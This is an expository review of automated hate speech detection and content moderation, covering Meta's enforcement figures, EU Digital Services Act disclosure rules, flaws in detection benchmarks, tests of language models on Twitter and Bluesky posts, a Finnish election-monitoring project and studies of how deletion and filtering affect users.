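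Precision is more informative because it measures mistakes relative to the number of removals. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was wrong. These figures cover every kind of violation, and precision for hate speech could be much lower. Earlier in the year, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gave a more flattering figure by reporting that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Most content is never a candidate for removal, so this percentage would be tiny even if many removals were mistaken.

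### Did hate increase?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported in June 2026 that hateful comments aimed at US lawmakers had risen from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after Meta reduced content moderation (Ynetnews, *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*). Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025" (The Star, *Watchdog*, 2026).

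Both could be right. Thirty thousand comments would hardly affect an average over everything people see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also counts only what its current rules forbid, so the kinds of posts it began allowing in January 2025 no longer raise prevalence, however many people see them. But comments to politicians aren't typical of the platform, and political events may have caused part of the increase.

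Reported prevalence can also change when a company measures it differently. At the end of 2025, the figure for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training and procedures for the people who label its samples. It has since begun using AI to label samples too. Without access to the samples, outsiders can't tell whether a trend reflects changes in users' behaviour, the rules or the measurement.

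User reports work only if the platform acts on them. Israel National News describes an ADL test in which Instagram left up 93% of the extremist and hateful content that ADL reported. In 20 cases, Instagram replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report. ADL chose and judged the posts itself, so the exact share depends on its view of the rules, but the 20 replies suggest that Instagram had too few staff or was unwilling to pay for more.

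Meta has used newer models on other kinds of content. It reports that language models helped reduce the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026. The comparison is imperfect because nudity is easier to define than hate, but the company evidently can reduce a problem with better software when it decides to.

Platforms may also have a financial reason not to hide toxic posts. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which hiding these posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there and the number of advertisements they saw. But advertisers and regulators can push platforms to moderate more. Germany's 2017 law on illegal content, for example, encouraged platforms to adopt automated moderation.

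### What European law makes platforms disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to receive reasons for moderation decisions and to complain about them. It also requires platforms to report what they use automated moderation for, what safeguards they apply, and how accurate it is, including its possible rate of error. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. This breakdown could show that a detector works in German but fails in Maltese. It does not cover Arabic, Turkish or other languages that are widely spoken in Europe but are not official EU languages.

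Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced a move from quarterly to half-yearly reports to match the EU's reporting schedule. Meta still breaks the data down by quarter, but the public has to wait longer for some of it.

The Act does not prescribe a single formula for the error rate, and a platform might base it on successful appeals. Suppose its software removes 1,000 posts, 50 authors appeal and 40 win. The platform could report an error rate of 4%, even if the software had wrongly removed 200 posts and most of their authors never appealed. This rate would also exclude hateful posts the software missed. To estimate how many it missed, someone has to label a random sample of all posts on the platform, as Ofcom's experts did with tweets.

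A platform's own rules still matter when a government intervenes. According to Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), when an authority in a member state orders Facebook to act against a post, staff first check the post against Meta's policies and remove it if it breaks them. If it doesn't, they check whether the order is valid, and may then block the post only in the country where it is allegedly illegal. A post that breaks Meta's rules can therefore disappear worldwide, while one that breaks only a national law may stay visible in other countries.

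### Who can see the data

Researchers could check platforms' claims if they had the platforms' data, but that data has become harder to get. Ofcom chose Twitter for its football study partly because Twitter, unlike most platforms, gave researchers data. Twitter ended free access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought it. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

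Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is meant to reopen researchers' access to data from very large platforms. Those who study risks to society in the EU can ask for data that is already public, such as posts and share counts. Since 29 October 2025, when detailed rules took effect, they can also apply for internal data. A national regulator first checks that they are independent of commercial interests, that the project needs the data and that they can keep it secure. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data, though it can ask for changes to the request to protect trade secrets or security.

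With Meta's internal data, researchers could settle several of the disputes about the company. They could draw a random sample of posts, have people from affected communities label them, and calculate what share of the hate Meta removed before and after January 2025.

Enforcement of the Act has been slow. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. That December, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. In 2026, Hartmann and colleagues still listed restricted data access among the ways platforms had withdrawn from earlier commitments. Researchers now have a legal right to much of the data they need, but only for research on risks in the EU. A group in New Zealand studying whether hate had grown there would have no equivalent right.

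Ethical practice still matters if access to data improves, because a researcher with a perfect sample of posts still has to decide who should label them. But better practice alone would not have given anyone access to Meta's data, or persuaded Meta to keep looking for hateful posts.

### Commercial use is not proof of benefit

Critics can accept that companies use detectors and still doubt that this helps the people targeted by hate speech. Most of the effects Jigsaw reported are benefits to publishers. Cofina, for example, saved at least two hours of staff time a day. The New York Times opened more articles to comments, which may be good for readers, but we don't know whether members of minorities felt more able to join in.

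The effects on users are also ambiguous. In a study by OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections, 44.7% of the people who edited a comment after a warning replaced or removed offensive words, 7.6% rewrote the comment entirely, and nearly half did neither. Changing "Keep the filthy Veldanians out of our cafés" to "Keep Veldanians out of our cafés" removes an offensive word and may lower the toxicity score, but the comment still calls for excluding Veldanians. FACEIT's 20% drop in toxic messages could likewise be partly due to players learning which words led to a ban.

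Heavy use also doesn't prove that a detector is accurate. Perspective did poorly in tests on representative samples of posts, although better than academic models. It handles 500 million requests a day, so even a small bias would affect many people.

HateLab comes closer to showing a benefit, because its users included a charity that works with victims. But the evidence for the dashboard is mainly a letter from the police official who ran the hub. He or she describes better monitoring and lower costs, but gives no figures on whether victims got help sooner or faced less abuse.

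## Do detectors work outside benchmarks?

A detector can score well on a benchmark and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags on a real platform. Suppose a platform receives one million posts and 0.7% of them are hateful, about the share researchers found in random samples of tweets from 2022. The platform's detector catches 90% of the hateful posts (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The table compares the detector's results on the platform with its results on a test set of the same size in which half the posts are hateful.

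| | Platform | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 7,000 | 500,000 |
| Other posts | 993,000 | 500,000 |
| Hateful posts flagged (90%) | 6,300 | 450,000 |
| Other posts flagged (5%) | 49,650 | 25,000 |
| Precision | 11% | 95% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. But the platform has 142 harmless posts for every hateful one, so a small error rate on harmless posts produces far more false alarms than there are hateful posts.

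To calculate this for any detector, let p be the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate, which is the share of non-hateful posts that the detector flags. Out of all posts, the detector rightly flags a share of r × p and wrongly flags a share of f × (1 − p). Its precision is therefore:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Precision is 50% when right and wrong flags are equally common, which means that r × p = f × (1 − p). Solving for f gives:

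f = r × p / (1 − p) = 0.9 × 0.007 / 0.993 ≈ 0.006

Even if the detector flagged only 0.6% of harmless posts, about an eighth of its current rate, half its flags would still be wrong. For 90% of its flags to be right, it could flag only about 0.07% of harmless posts, or one in 1,400. A benchmark with 1,000 harmless posts is too small to measure such a rate, because the detector would make fewer than one mistake on them on average.

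The calculation assumes that the false positive rate is the same on a platform as on the benchmark, which may be too pessimistic. Researchers who build benchmarks by searching for slurs collect many harmless posts that contain them, and these are harder to classify than ordinary posts such as recipes and football reports. However, most of the other faults in benchmarks make detectors look better than they are.

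### Overlapping data and two prolific users

A test set built with a keyword search leaves out hateful posts that contain none of the keywords, such as "Keep Veldanians out of our cafés", so researchers don't learn how their detector handles them. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), a research team ran its best model on new Facebook posts and asked people who knew the local context to label a sample. The model flagged harmless posts that contained typical hate terms and missed hateful posts that didn't.

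Some published scores were also too high because the training and test data overlapped. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), Arango, Pérez and Poblete reran two detectors with reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% on Waseem and Hovy's dataset. Badjatiya and colleagues, who built one of them, had used all the labelled tweets, including those held out for testing, to learn how to represent words. Agrawal and Awekar, who built the other, had included each hateful tweet three times to get more examples of hate, but they made the copies before setting the test data aside, so the same tweet could appear in both the training and test data.

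Arango and colleagues calculate that if 15% of the data goes into the test set, about 38% of the hateful tweets will have copies in both the training and test sets. But a hateful tweet in the test set has about a 98% chance of having a copy in the training data, since each of its two other copies has an 85% chance of landing there (1 − 0.15² ≈ 0.98). A program could do well on such a test just by memorising tweets.

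Another weakness of the dataset, which neither team had noticed, was that two users had written 65% of its hateful tweets. A program that could recognise these two users' tweets but no other hate speech would get an F1 of 87%.

| Macro-averaged F1 | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated as published | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| Overlap removed | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| Same dataset, new authors | 43.9% | 34.9% |
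| New dataset, also from Twitter | 47.5% | 47.2% |

The test with new authors is harsh, because one user wrote more than 90% of the racist tweets, and setting that user's tweets apart leaves few by anyone else. But the scores on the new dataset are almost as low. Arango and colleagues also showed that better sampling helps. They allowed at most 250 tweets per user in each category and added hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. The resulting training set was half the size of the original, but the detectors trained on it did much better on the new dataset. Their F1 for hateful tweets rose from about 21% to 53% for one and 62% for the other.

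Later models lost less performance when researchers tested them on another dataset, but Yin and Zubiaga report that the macro-averaged F1 of BERT models still fell by 2 to 30 points. The performance of newer language models also depends on the benchmark. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 93% accurate on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, where the hate is explicit. On another dataset it was 76% accurate, and its macro-averaged F1 was only 0.48.

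### Testing one kind of sentence at a time

A single score also doesn't show which posts a detector gets wrong. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) used functional testing, a software engineering method in which each test checks one specific ability. They interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American non-governmental organisations that deal with online hate. Most interviewees had been targets themselves. Several worried that moderation systems would remove counterspeech, because people who object to a hateful post often quote it.

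The team developed 29 tests with 3,728 short sentences from the interviews and earlier research. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble them. The table shows the accuracy of two BERT models and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, on six of the tests. It replaces the groups in the original sentences with Veldanians.

| Sentence | Correct label | BERT models | Perspective | SiftNinja |
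|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate Veldanians" | Hateful | 89%, 91% | 99% | 8% |
| "Veldanians are a cancr" | Hateful | 59%, 48% | 74% | 0% |
| "No Veldanian deserves to die" | Not hateful | 13%, 12% | 4% | 96% |
| "Statements like 'Veldanians are scum' are deeply hurtful" | Not hateful | 27%, 33% | 16% | 80% |
| "I live with two Veldanians" | Not hateful | 21%, 59% | 84% | 100% |
| "I'm the freshest veldo in the room" | Not hateful | 40%, 33% | 28% | 19% |

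SiftNinja seems to handle harmless sentences well only because it flagged few sentences of any kind. The other three relied heavily on particular words. Perspective flagged 96% of the sentences that rejected hate, so a platform that used it to delete posts automatically would often have removed posts defending Veldanians.

HateCheck reveals such weaknesses well, but a high score doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere. It includes only sentences with a clear answer, and at least four of five annotators agreed on each one. It leaves out humour because whether a joke is hateful depends on people's values. It also leaves out anything that requires knowledge of the conversation. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages but dropped reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

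### A random day on Twitter

Testing a detector on ordinary posts requires a random sample, which has to be large because hate is rare. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from a collection of nearly all public tweets posted in the 24 hours starting on 21 September 2022, about 375 million including retweets. They removed the retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random in each of eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They drew another 20,000 from each of four countries where Twitter users mostly write in English: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States.

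Three trained annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and each tweet received the majority label. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

The researchers then tested Perspective, popular open-source classifiers and two language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. They compared the detectors by average precision, which is high if a detector ranks hateful posts above the rest. Across all detectors, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on older academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay.

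The 9.4% is an average over strong and weak detectors. Averaging only the best detector for each language or country gives about 20%, and Perspective reached 42.9% on Indian tweets. The three kinds of test also differ in the share of posts that are hateful. A program that scored posts at random would get an average precision roughly equal to that share, which is about 0.7% on HateDay but 69% on the English version of HateCheck. So part of the drop from 87.2% to 9.4% comes from hate being rarer rather than from the posts being harder to classify. Whatever the cause, a platform's moderators still have to search through the harmless posts.

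Offensive tweets that did not attack a group were a major cause of false alarms. They made up 32% of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample, and in five of the twelve samples they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top. Other false alarms were tweets that quoted someone else's hate speech, or replies that the researchers themselves could not judge without the rest of the conversation.

Hatred of political groups was especially common among the hateful tweets that detectors missed. It accounted for up to 66% of hate speech in the German sample, but few academic datasets cover it. Detectors did better where the groups covered by academic datasets more closely matched those that people attacked, with a correlation of 0.76. Performance showed no such relationship with the amount of training data. This suggests which data to collect, but the evidence is only twelve data points. India,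 for example, had both a good match and the highest prevalence of hate speech, and higher prevalence by itself raises average precision.

The best detectors averaged 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. English did poorly at 10.1%, although it has the most training data. An open-source classifier made for Nigeria reached 30.9% there, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. The researchers suggest the Nigerian classifier did better partly because its training data used the same definition of hate speech as their annotation guidelines.

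These results rule out using the detectors to remove posts automatically, but moderators could still use them to decide which posts to read first. If moderators read the highest-scored 10% of all tweets, they would find 70% to 90% of the hate in most samples, but only 40% in Turkish. In English alone, they would have to read 5.1 million tweets a day. Reading only the top 1% would find 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples. In the example with one million posts, moderators would read 10,000 and find between 1,400 and 2,800 of the 7,000 hateful ones. That is much better than reading posts at random, but most of the hate would stay up.

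These results cover detectors available in 2024. Both language models had only eight billion parameters each, because the researchers had limited computing power. The finding that older kinds of classifiers beat them is therefore weak evidence about the large models that platforms can use now. HateDay contains only text, and its sample from Kenya has just 31 hateful tweets, so the scores for Kenya are uncertain.

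### When the benchmark score goes up and the detector is still wrong

Wong's attempt to measure hate speech in New Zealand shows that a benchmark score can be a poor guide to how a detector will perform in a new place. The first version of the model found no hate speech there, despite an accuracy of 0.89 on held-out tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. Hate speech is rare in that dataset, so the model could do badly on hateful tweets and lose little accuracy, but its macro-averaged F1 was only 0.59.

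The second version, which Wong had adapted to New Zealand tweets, scored much better, with an accuracy of 0.90 and a macro-averaged F1 of 0.77. But this version flagged "bugger" and "digger" as hate speech.

Wong became suspicious because the model found a similar number of hateful posts every year, between 486 and 588. Wong found the problem by looking at the words in those posts, but could not calculate precision or recall without labelled posts from New Zealand. A few people could have estimated precision in an afternoon by reading 200 of the flagged posts. Estimating recall takes more work, because if 0.7% of tweets are hateful, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about 70 hateful ones.

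### Larger language models on real posts

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026), a follow-up to HateDay, enlarged the sample to 540,000 tweets from the same day and tested GPT-5.1, a far larger language model than those in the first study. Given a definition of hate speech but no labelled examples, GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets but also flagged a great many harmless ones. No detector in the study had both high precision and high recall in any language.

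Some of GPT-5.1's false alarms may be due to its instructions. The annotators followed Twitter's policy, under which a hateful tweet had to promote violence against a protected group or attack it directly. But the prompt also listed "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as a common form of hate speech. A model that followed the prompt could flag tweets that the annotators had correctly labeled as not hateful. The researchers used only one prompt, so we can't tell how much a stricter one would have reduced false alarms.

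More recent models did better on Bluesky, a smaller platform whose posts and moderation decisions are public. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,000 random posts from 2025 according to Bluesky's rules and found that 2.7% broke them. They then gave several models the written policy and the posts, including any images. The table also shows results for another 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, of which the researchers judged 84% to be violations.

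| | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, moderated posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 62% | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 0.22 | 0.91 |

The best models are real progress. They found five times as many violations as Bluesky's system, which combines software with human moderators. They also found at least 84% of the violations in a set of posts that closely resembled moderated ones but that Bluesky had left alone. But much of the gap between benchmarks and real use remains. When tested only on the moderated posts, the models all seem equally good and nearly perfect, but on random posts even the best one was wrong about almost half of those it flagged.

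The figures cover all of Bluesky's rules, including those on pornography and self-harm, so they can't be compared directly with HateDay. Hate speech is rarer than violations in general. Gemini 3.5's results imply a false positive rate of about 1.5%. If it had the same recall and false positive rate for hate speech alone, at a prevalence of 0.7%, its precision would be about 24%. This estimate may be too low, because some of its mistakes probably involved nudity or other content unrelated to hate. The random sample contained only about 27 violations, so recalls of 62% and 67% differ by one or two posts.

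Newer models still do worse in some languages than in others. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), Claude beat detectors based on Llama in English and French, but both flagged too many harmless texts in Greek. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of functional tests for Southeast Asian languages, found that most models did well in Vietnamese and Indonesian, while several open models struggled with Tamil and Tagalog. Further training on hate speech from social media reduced the false alarms, so some of this gap seems fixable with local data.

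### What a written policy can and can't fix

On Bluesky, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did when the written policy gave only a short description of each label. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and improved F1 by up to 25%.

Those detailed rules mostly concerned sexual and violent images, because Majumdar and colleagues could get them only for labels that Bluesky applies automatically. Human moderators assign the labels for intolerance and threats, using rules that Bluesky doesn't publish. The models therefore had the least guidance on the posts most similar to hate speech. A platform that gave models its internal rules might get better results.

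Longer policies may cause new problems. Bluesky's has about 3,000 words and Meta's about 26,000. When the researchers asked Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 which of Bluesky's 177 rules supported their decisions, 40% of the rules were never cited by either model. Some of those rules may not have applied to the posts, but a model also may not use all of a long policy. Neumann and Turk argue that a policy in a prompt can never fully control what a model does, even if better models solve the current problems with bias and with languages other than English.

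Models built for safety do not necessarily follow a policy better than general models. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), one of the main innovations of Meta's Llama Guard is that administrators can give it a new policy without retraining it. But on random Bluesky posts, its F1 was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was based on, and adding the full policy did not close the gap.

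Majumdar and colleagues also tried giving the models earlier moderation decisions as examples instead of rules. Gemini 3.5 then scored an F1 of 0.59, about the same as with the policy, but this took about three times as much time and money.

### The cost of checking every post

Running the commercial models on all 4,000 posts in the Bluesky study cost between $17 and $63 for each set of instructions, or roughly $4,000 to $16,000 per million posts. Gemma 4, which anyone can run on their own hardware, processed 49 posts a minute with the full policy. At that speed, one copy would take about two weeks to process a million posts.

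People are slower and more expensive than language models. In a simulation of human review, the follow-up to HateDay assumed that moderators of English tweets earn $20 an hour and check 100 tweets in that time, or 20 cents per tweet. The language models cost about 0.4 to 1.6 cents per tweet. A platform could therefore use a cheap classifier to rank all posts, a language model to check the highest-scored ones, and people to decide the remaining cases. This combination would need its own test on random posts, because the language model might repeat the classifier's mistakes.

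Ranking also works better if the platform considers how many people are likely to see a post. In the follow-up, two-thirds of hateful tweets got no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while 11% received 80% of all such engagement. Tonneau and colleagues therefore simulated moderators who started with tweets that were both likely to be hateful and already popular. With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, they would have prevented about a quarter of the engagement with hate speech.

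Preventing 80% would require many more moderators. The paper's main text estimates the cost at 2.9% of Twitter's yearly revenue, but its supplement gives 7.9%, although both estimates appear to be based on three people reading each tweet, at 100 tweets an hour. The researchers conclude that this would cost less than the largest possible fines, which are 6% of global revenue in the European Union and 10% in the United Kingdom, but the higher estimate exceeds the European limit. With one reader per tweet and faster work, the cost falls to as little as 1.3%.

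Twitter could probably have moderated more hate speech than it did, even with the detectors of 2022. Five months after that day in September, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and users had deleted some of the missing ones themselves. Scams and sexual content were considerably more likely to disappear, which suggests Twitter's priorities were part of the problem.

### Mistakes and disagreements

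Some errors are technical. Everyone would agree that "digger" is not hate speech and that "No Veldanian deserves to die" defends Veldanians. Current language models are much less likely to make such mistakes.

Other errors are due to missing information. If somebody replies "they say it themselves", even a better model can't determine whether the reply is hateful without the post it answers. Platforms have that post and know who wrote it. An example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the poster's username and profile along with the content. Tests on single tweets may therefore underestimate what a platform could achieve.

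Many of the remaining errors, however, are hard to separate from disagreements between people. Of 423 hateful tweets in the follow-up to HateDay, all three annotators had originally labelled 103 as hateful, two had for 151, and only one had for 169. Discussion or a review by the lead researcher settled the final label. The average annotator had therefore recognised only about 61% of these tweets (780 of 1,269 possible votes), although all the annotators were trained native speakers following the same written rules. A detector that missed a third of the tweets would have had slightly higher recall than the average annotator.

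Current models differ in a similar way. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually gave a Bluesky post the same label, but Gemma 4 often labeled posts rude that Qwen 3.5 labeled safe. In these cases, Gemma 4's explanations tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5's tended to cite the exceptions to it. These explanations may not reflect what produced the labels. Still, two human moderators could easily disagree in the same way, and more computing power wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

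Definitions also affect how well a detector seems to work. Yin and Zubiaga found that detectors transfer better between datasets for broad labels such as "toxic" or "offensive" than for hate speech, which researchers define less consistently. Even within one dataset, a detector may not apply the definition the dataset's creators intended. *DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) introduces a procedure to check this and reports gaps between definition and behaviour on six popular datasets.

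The two studies of the same day on Twitter show how much results depend on the definition of hate speech. HateDay counted attacks on political groups as hate speech. The follow-up used Twitter's policy, which doesn't protect such groups, and its supplement lists 706 hateful tweets in a random sample of 240,000, or 0.29% (the main text gives an average of 0.42%). In Nigeria, the best average precision fell from 30.9% in HateDay to 5% in the follow-up, and the local classifier that performed best under HateDay's definition no longer did.

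A narrower definition of hate speech also makes it harder to keep false alarms down to an acceptable share of flags, because fewer posts qualify. At a prevalence of 0.29%, a detector with 90% recall could wrongly flag at most about 0.26% of other posts if half its flags were to be correct. Flagging "Greens are vermin", one of HateDay's examples from Germany, would be correct under one study's definition and a false alarm under the other's.

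## What happens when detectors are put to use?

Disagreement about the definition also shaped a 2017 Finnish project in which a public authority used a detector to look for hate speech by candidates in municipal elections. *The Datafication of Hate* describes the project from its planning to the complaints afterwards. Its authors helped build the detector, so they could report decisions that published papers usually leave out, but they were also judging their own work.

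A non-governmental organisation started the project. A second one joined, along with a software company and the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, a government body legally required to counter discrimination. Researchers from two universities joined later. The project had no funding of its own. Every day in the month before the election, the team would collect candidates' public posts from Facebook and Twitter and score them with the detector. Lawyers at the Ombudsman's office would then read the posts, starting with the highest-scoring, and decide what to do. The partners told all the political parties about the monitoring in advance.

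### From many labels to one

The researchers started from a Council of Europe definition that covers more than Finnish criminal law does. They planned to rate the severity of each training message from 0 (neutral) to 3 (clearly hate speech). They also planned to label which of five features it had, such as a call to discriminate or a threat of violence, and which of 14 groups it targeted. Rating severity alone took so long that they dropped the other labels.

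Four annotators spent almost six hours labelling batches of 100 messages and discussing their disagreements before their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose above 0.7. One of them had never come across "John of the night", a Finnish slur for people of colour, and so thought a message that used it was about a particular person.

For training, the researchers merged levels 0 to 2 into a single category, so an angry insinuation about immigrants at level 2 would have had the same label as a post about a school fair. "Keep Veldanians out of our cafés" might have been recorded as a call to discriminate against a nationality, but the detector would have learned only that it was hate speech.

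The published test scores imply that the team tested its detectors on 305 messages, of which 86 (28%) were hateful. The detector it chose combined a bag of words with a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary that best separates two categories. Its precision was 0.79 and its recall 0.31, so it found 27 of the 86 hateful messages and wrongly flagged seven others. One alternative found 52 but wrongly flagged 44. The team chose the first detector because it was the best at ranking messages, and lawyers would read from the top of the list.

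### Five posts out of 26,618

Only a minority of the more than 33,000 candidates campaigned publicly on social media. The team collected 26,618 posts from 6,400 Facebook pages and 1,308 Twitter profiles, and the detector flagged 205 of them. The lawyers found five posts that required action and 43 that came close to hate speech. They reported one post to the police, but a person had found it without the detector. They also sent two letters to parties about their candidates' messages.

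Even if all five posts had been among the 205 flagged, only 2.4% of the flags would have led to action. Counting the 43 borderline posts would raise this to 23%, still far below the 79% precision in the test. Hate speech was much rarer among candidates' posts than in the test set, which alone would have caused many more false alarms. The detector had also been trained on messages by ordinary citizens, and the lawyers may have applied a stricter standard than the annotators. The detector's scores improved during the month as the team retrained it on the lawyers' labels.

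The results don't show whether the monitoring made candidates behave better. The candidates knew about it and may have been more careful, but the team had no comparable group of unmonitored candidates.

### Spreadsheets and death threats

One partner had imagined a dashboard showing the level of anger in the campaign, but the lawyers got spreadsheets. The interviewee from the Ombudsman's office complained about having to read far too many posts because the detector "couldn't be trusted in any way". Another partner thought the annotators should have known from the beginning that angry speech is not always criminal. The non-governmental organisations still considered the project a useful pilot because they learned how much human work a detector requires.

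The public reaction was much worse. After one of the universities issued a press release, participants, especially the Ombudsman's staff, received abuse and even death threats. The Finns Party's online newspaper attacked the project, and one of the party's members submitted a formal question about it to the Minister of Justice. Online critics compared the monitoring to the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. The researchers concluded that the tool's most visible result was more hate speech, much of it aimed at the people who had used it.

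Some of the criticism was well informed. One forum user called the detector an "opinion algorithm" because its makers had decided what counted as hate speech. That was a fair description of how they had trained it, even though several partners had at first hoped that software would be more objective than a person. But it doesn't mean the makers chose their definition to silence a party.

### What a better model would have changed

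Some of the project's problems came from the technology of 2017, but others came from decisions the partners would still have to make today.

| Problem in 2017 | What a current model would change |
|---|---|
| A bag of words loses the order and context that make "Send them all back home" hateful | It would probably recognise the meaning |
| The detector treated images and emojis as empty space | It could process many of them |
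| The team had to build a Finnish detector from scratch | It could start with a general model, but would still need a test in Finnish |
| The team left out conversations to avoid collecting ordinary citizens' posts | Nothing, because this was a decision about privacy |
| Annotators and lawyers differed over what required action | It could apply a clearer rule, but the partners would have to agree on one |
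| Critics objected to a public authority monitoring political speech | Nothing, and a more powerful model might alarm them more |

The researchers call turning hate into numbers "datafication". Annotators first reduced each message to a level from 0 to 3, and the software then reduced its words to numbers. Each step removed something that might matter, such as irony or the history behind a phrase. The team knew about the Rabat factors, for instance, but left most of the context and the likely harm for the lawyers to assess. The researchers admit that they followed standard machine learning practice even where it conflicted with what they knew about hate speech.

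This criticism doesn't rule out using detectors. A court also has to reduce a complicated case to a verdict, but it first hears evidence about the context and then gives reasons that the accused can challenge. The Finnish lawyers could also do some of this because the detector only suggested what to read. The danger would have been greater if the office had treated a high score as a finding of guilt.

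The researchers recommend that future projects retrain detectors continuously and use annotators who know both the local slurs and the law. They also want detectors to take into account the speaker, the conversation and the size of the audience, and developers to be open about how they made the training data. Such openness can be hard. In their own project, they published the code but kept the training messages private, partly to avoid spreading hate, and readers can learn little from the code without those messages.

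### Deleting a comment and warning its author

Large platforms can measure effects on behaviour much better than the Finnish team could, because they can compare very large numbers of similar users. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied 412 million English comments that US adults posted on Facebook in summer 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned the users who posted them.

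The researchers compared comments just above a threshold with comments just below it, which should have been nearly identical apart from what Facebook did to them. Because user reports and other systems also affected what Facebook deleted, crossing the threshold made deletion more likely but not certain. The researchers corrected for this as follows:

effect of deletion = jump in later violations at the threshold / jump in the probability of deletion at the threshold

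For example, suppose that crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 20% to 70%, and that authors just above it commit 0.06 fewer violations in the following week. The estimated effect of a deletion is then 0.06 / 0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations.

After Facebook deleted a comment by someone with no recent violations, it acted against 0.12 fewer of that person's comments in the following week, compared with an average of 0.23 for people just below the deletion threshold. People whose comments were deleted also posted about a third less that week, which explains part of the drop. Over four weeks, the effect on posting was no longer significant, but the reduction in violations remained. A deletion also reduced violations by other participants in threads with up to 20 earlier comments, but had no significant effect in longer threads.

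Hiding a comment had no significant effect on later violations. One possible reason is that Facebook warned people when it deleted their comments but not when it hid them. The study can't separate the effect of deletion from that of the warning or, for repeat offenders, a one-day posting ban. It also counted only violations that Facebook acted on, so someone who learned to word threats in ways Facebook missed would seem to have improved. The results apply to comments near the thresholds and to violent speech, and might be different for a nonviolent comment such as "Keep Veldanians out of our cafés".

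### Hiding posts from readers

In two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, filtering offensive content also left users' behaviour unchanged (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*). Each trial followed 100,000 users. The 2022 filter could hide a comment only after someone reported it, so it reduced views of offensive comments by just 12%. The second trial began in November 2023 and used Perspective to hide posts and comments soon after publication. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but people didn't visit the site more or write more, and what they wrote was no less offensive.

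Grüning and Katsaros conclude that the weakness of the first filter cannot explain the lack of effect. But even the second filter removed very little from most people's feeds. In the control group, only about one in 1,700 viewed posts was offensive by the trial's standard, so most people had hardly anything to react to. The trial also randomised whose feed was filtered, rather than whose posts were hidden from others. It is good evidence about readers on a fairly polite network, but it did not test whether hiding people's posts deters them from writing more.

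Hiding toxic content from social media users can make their own posts less toxic. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For a randomly chosen half, the extension hid any text that its software predicted at least 30% of annotators would call toxic. Over six weeks, it hid 7% of what they would have seen in the browser. Their own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, which suggests that people partly imitate the tone around them. They also spent 9% less time on Facebook.

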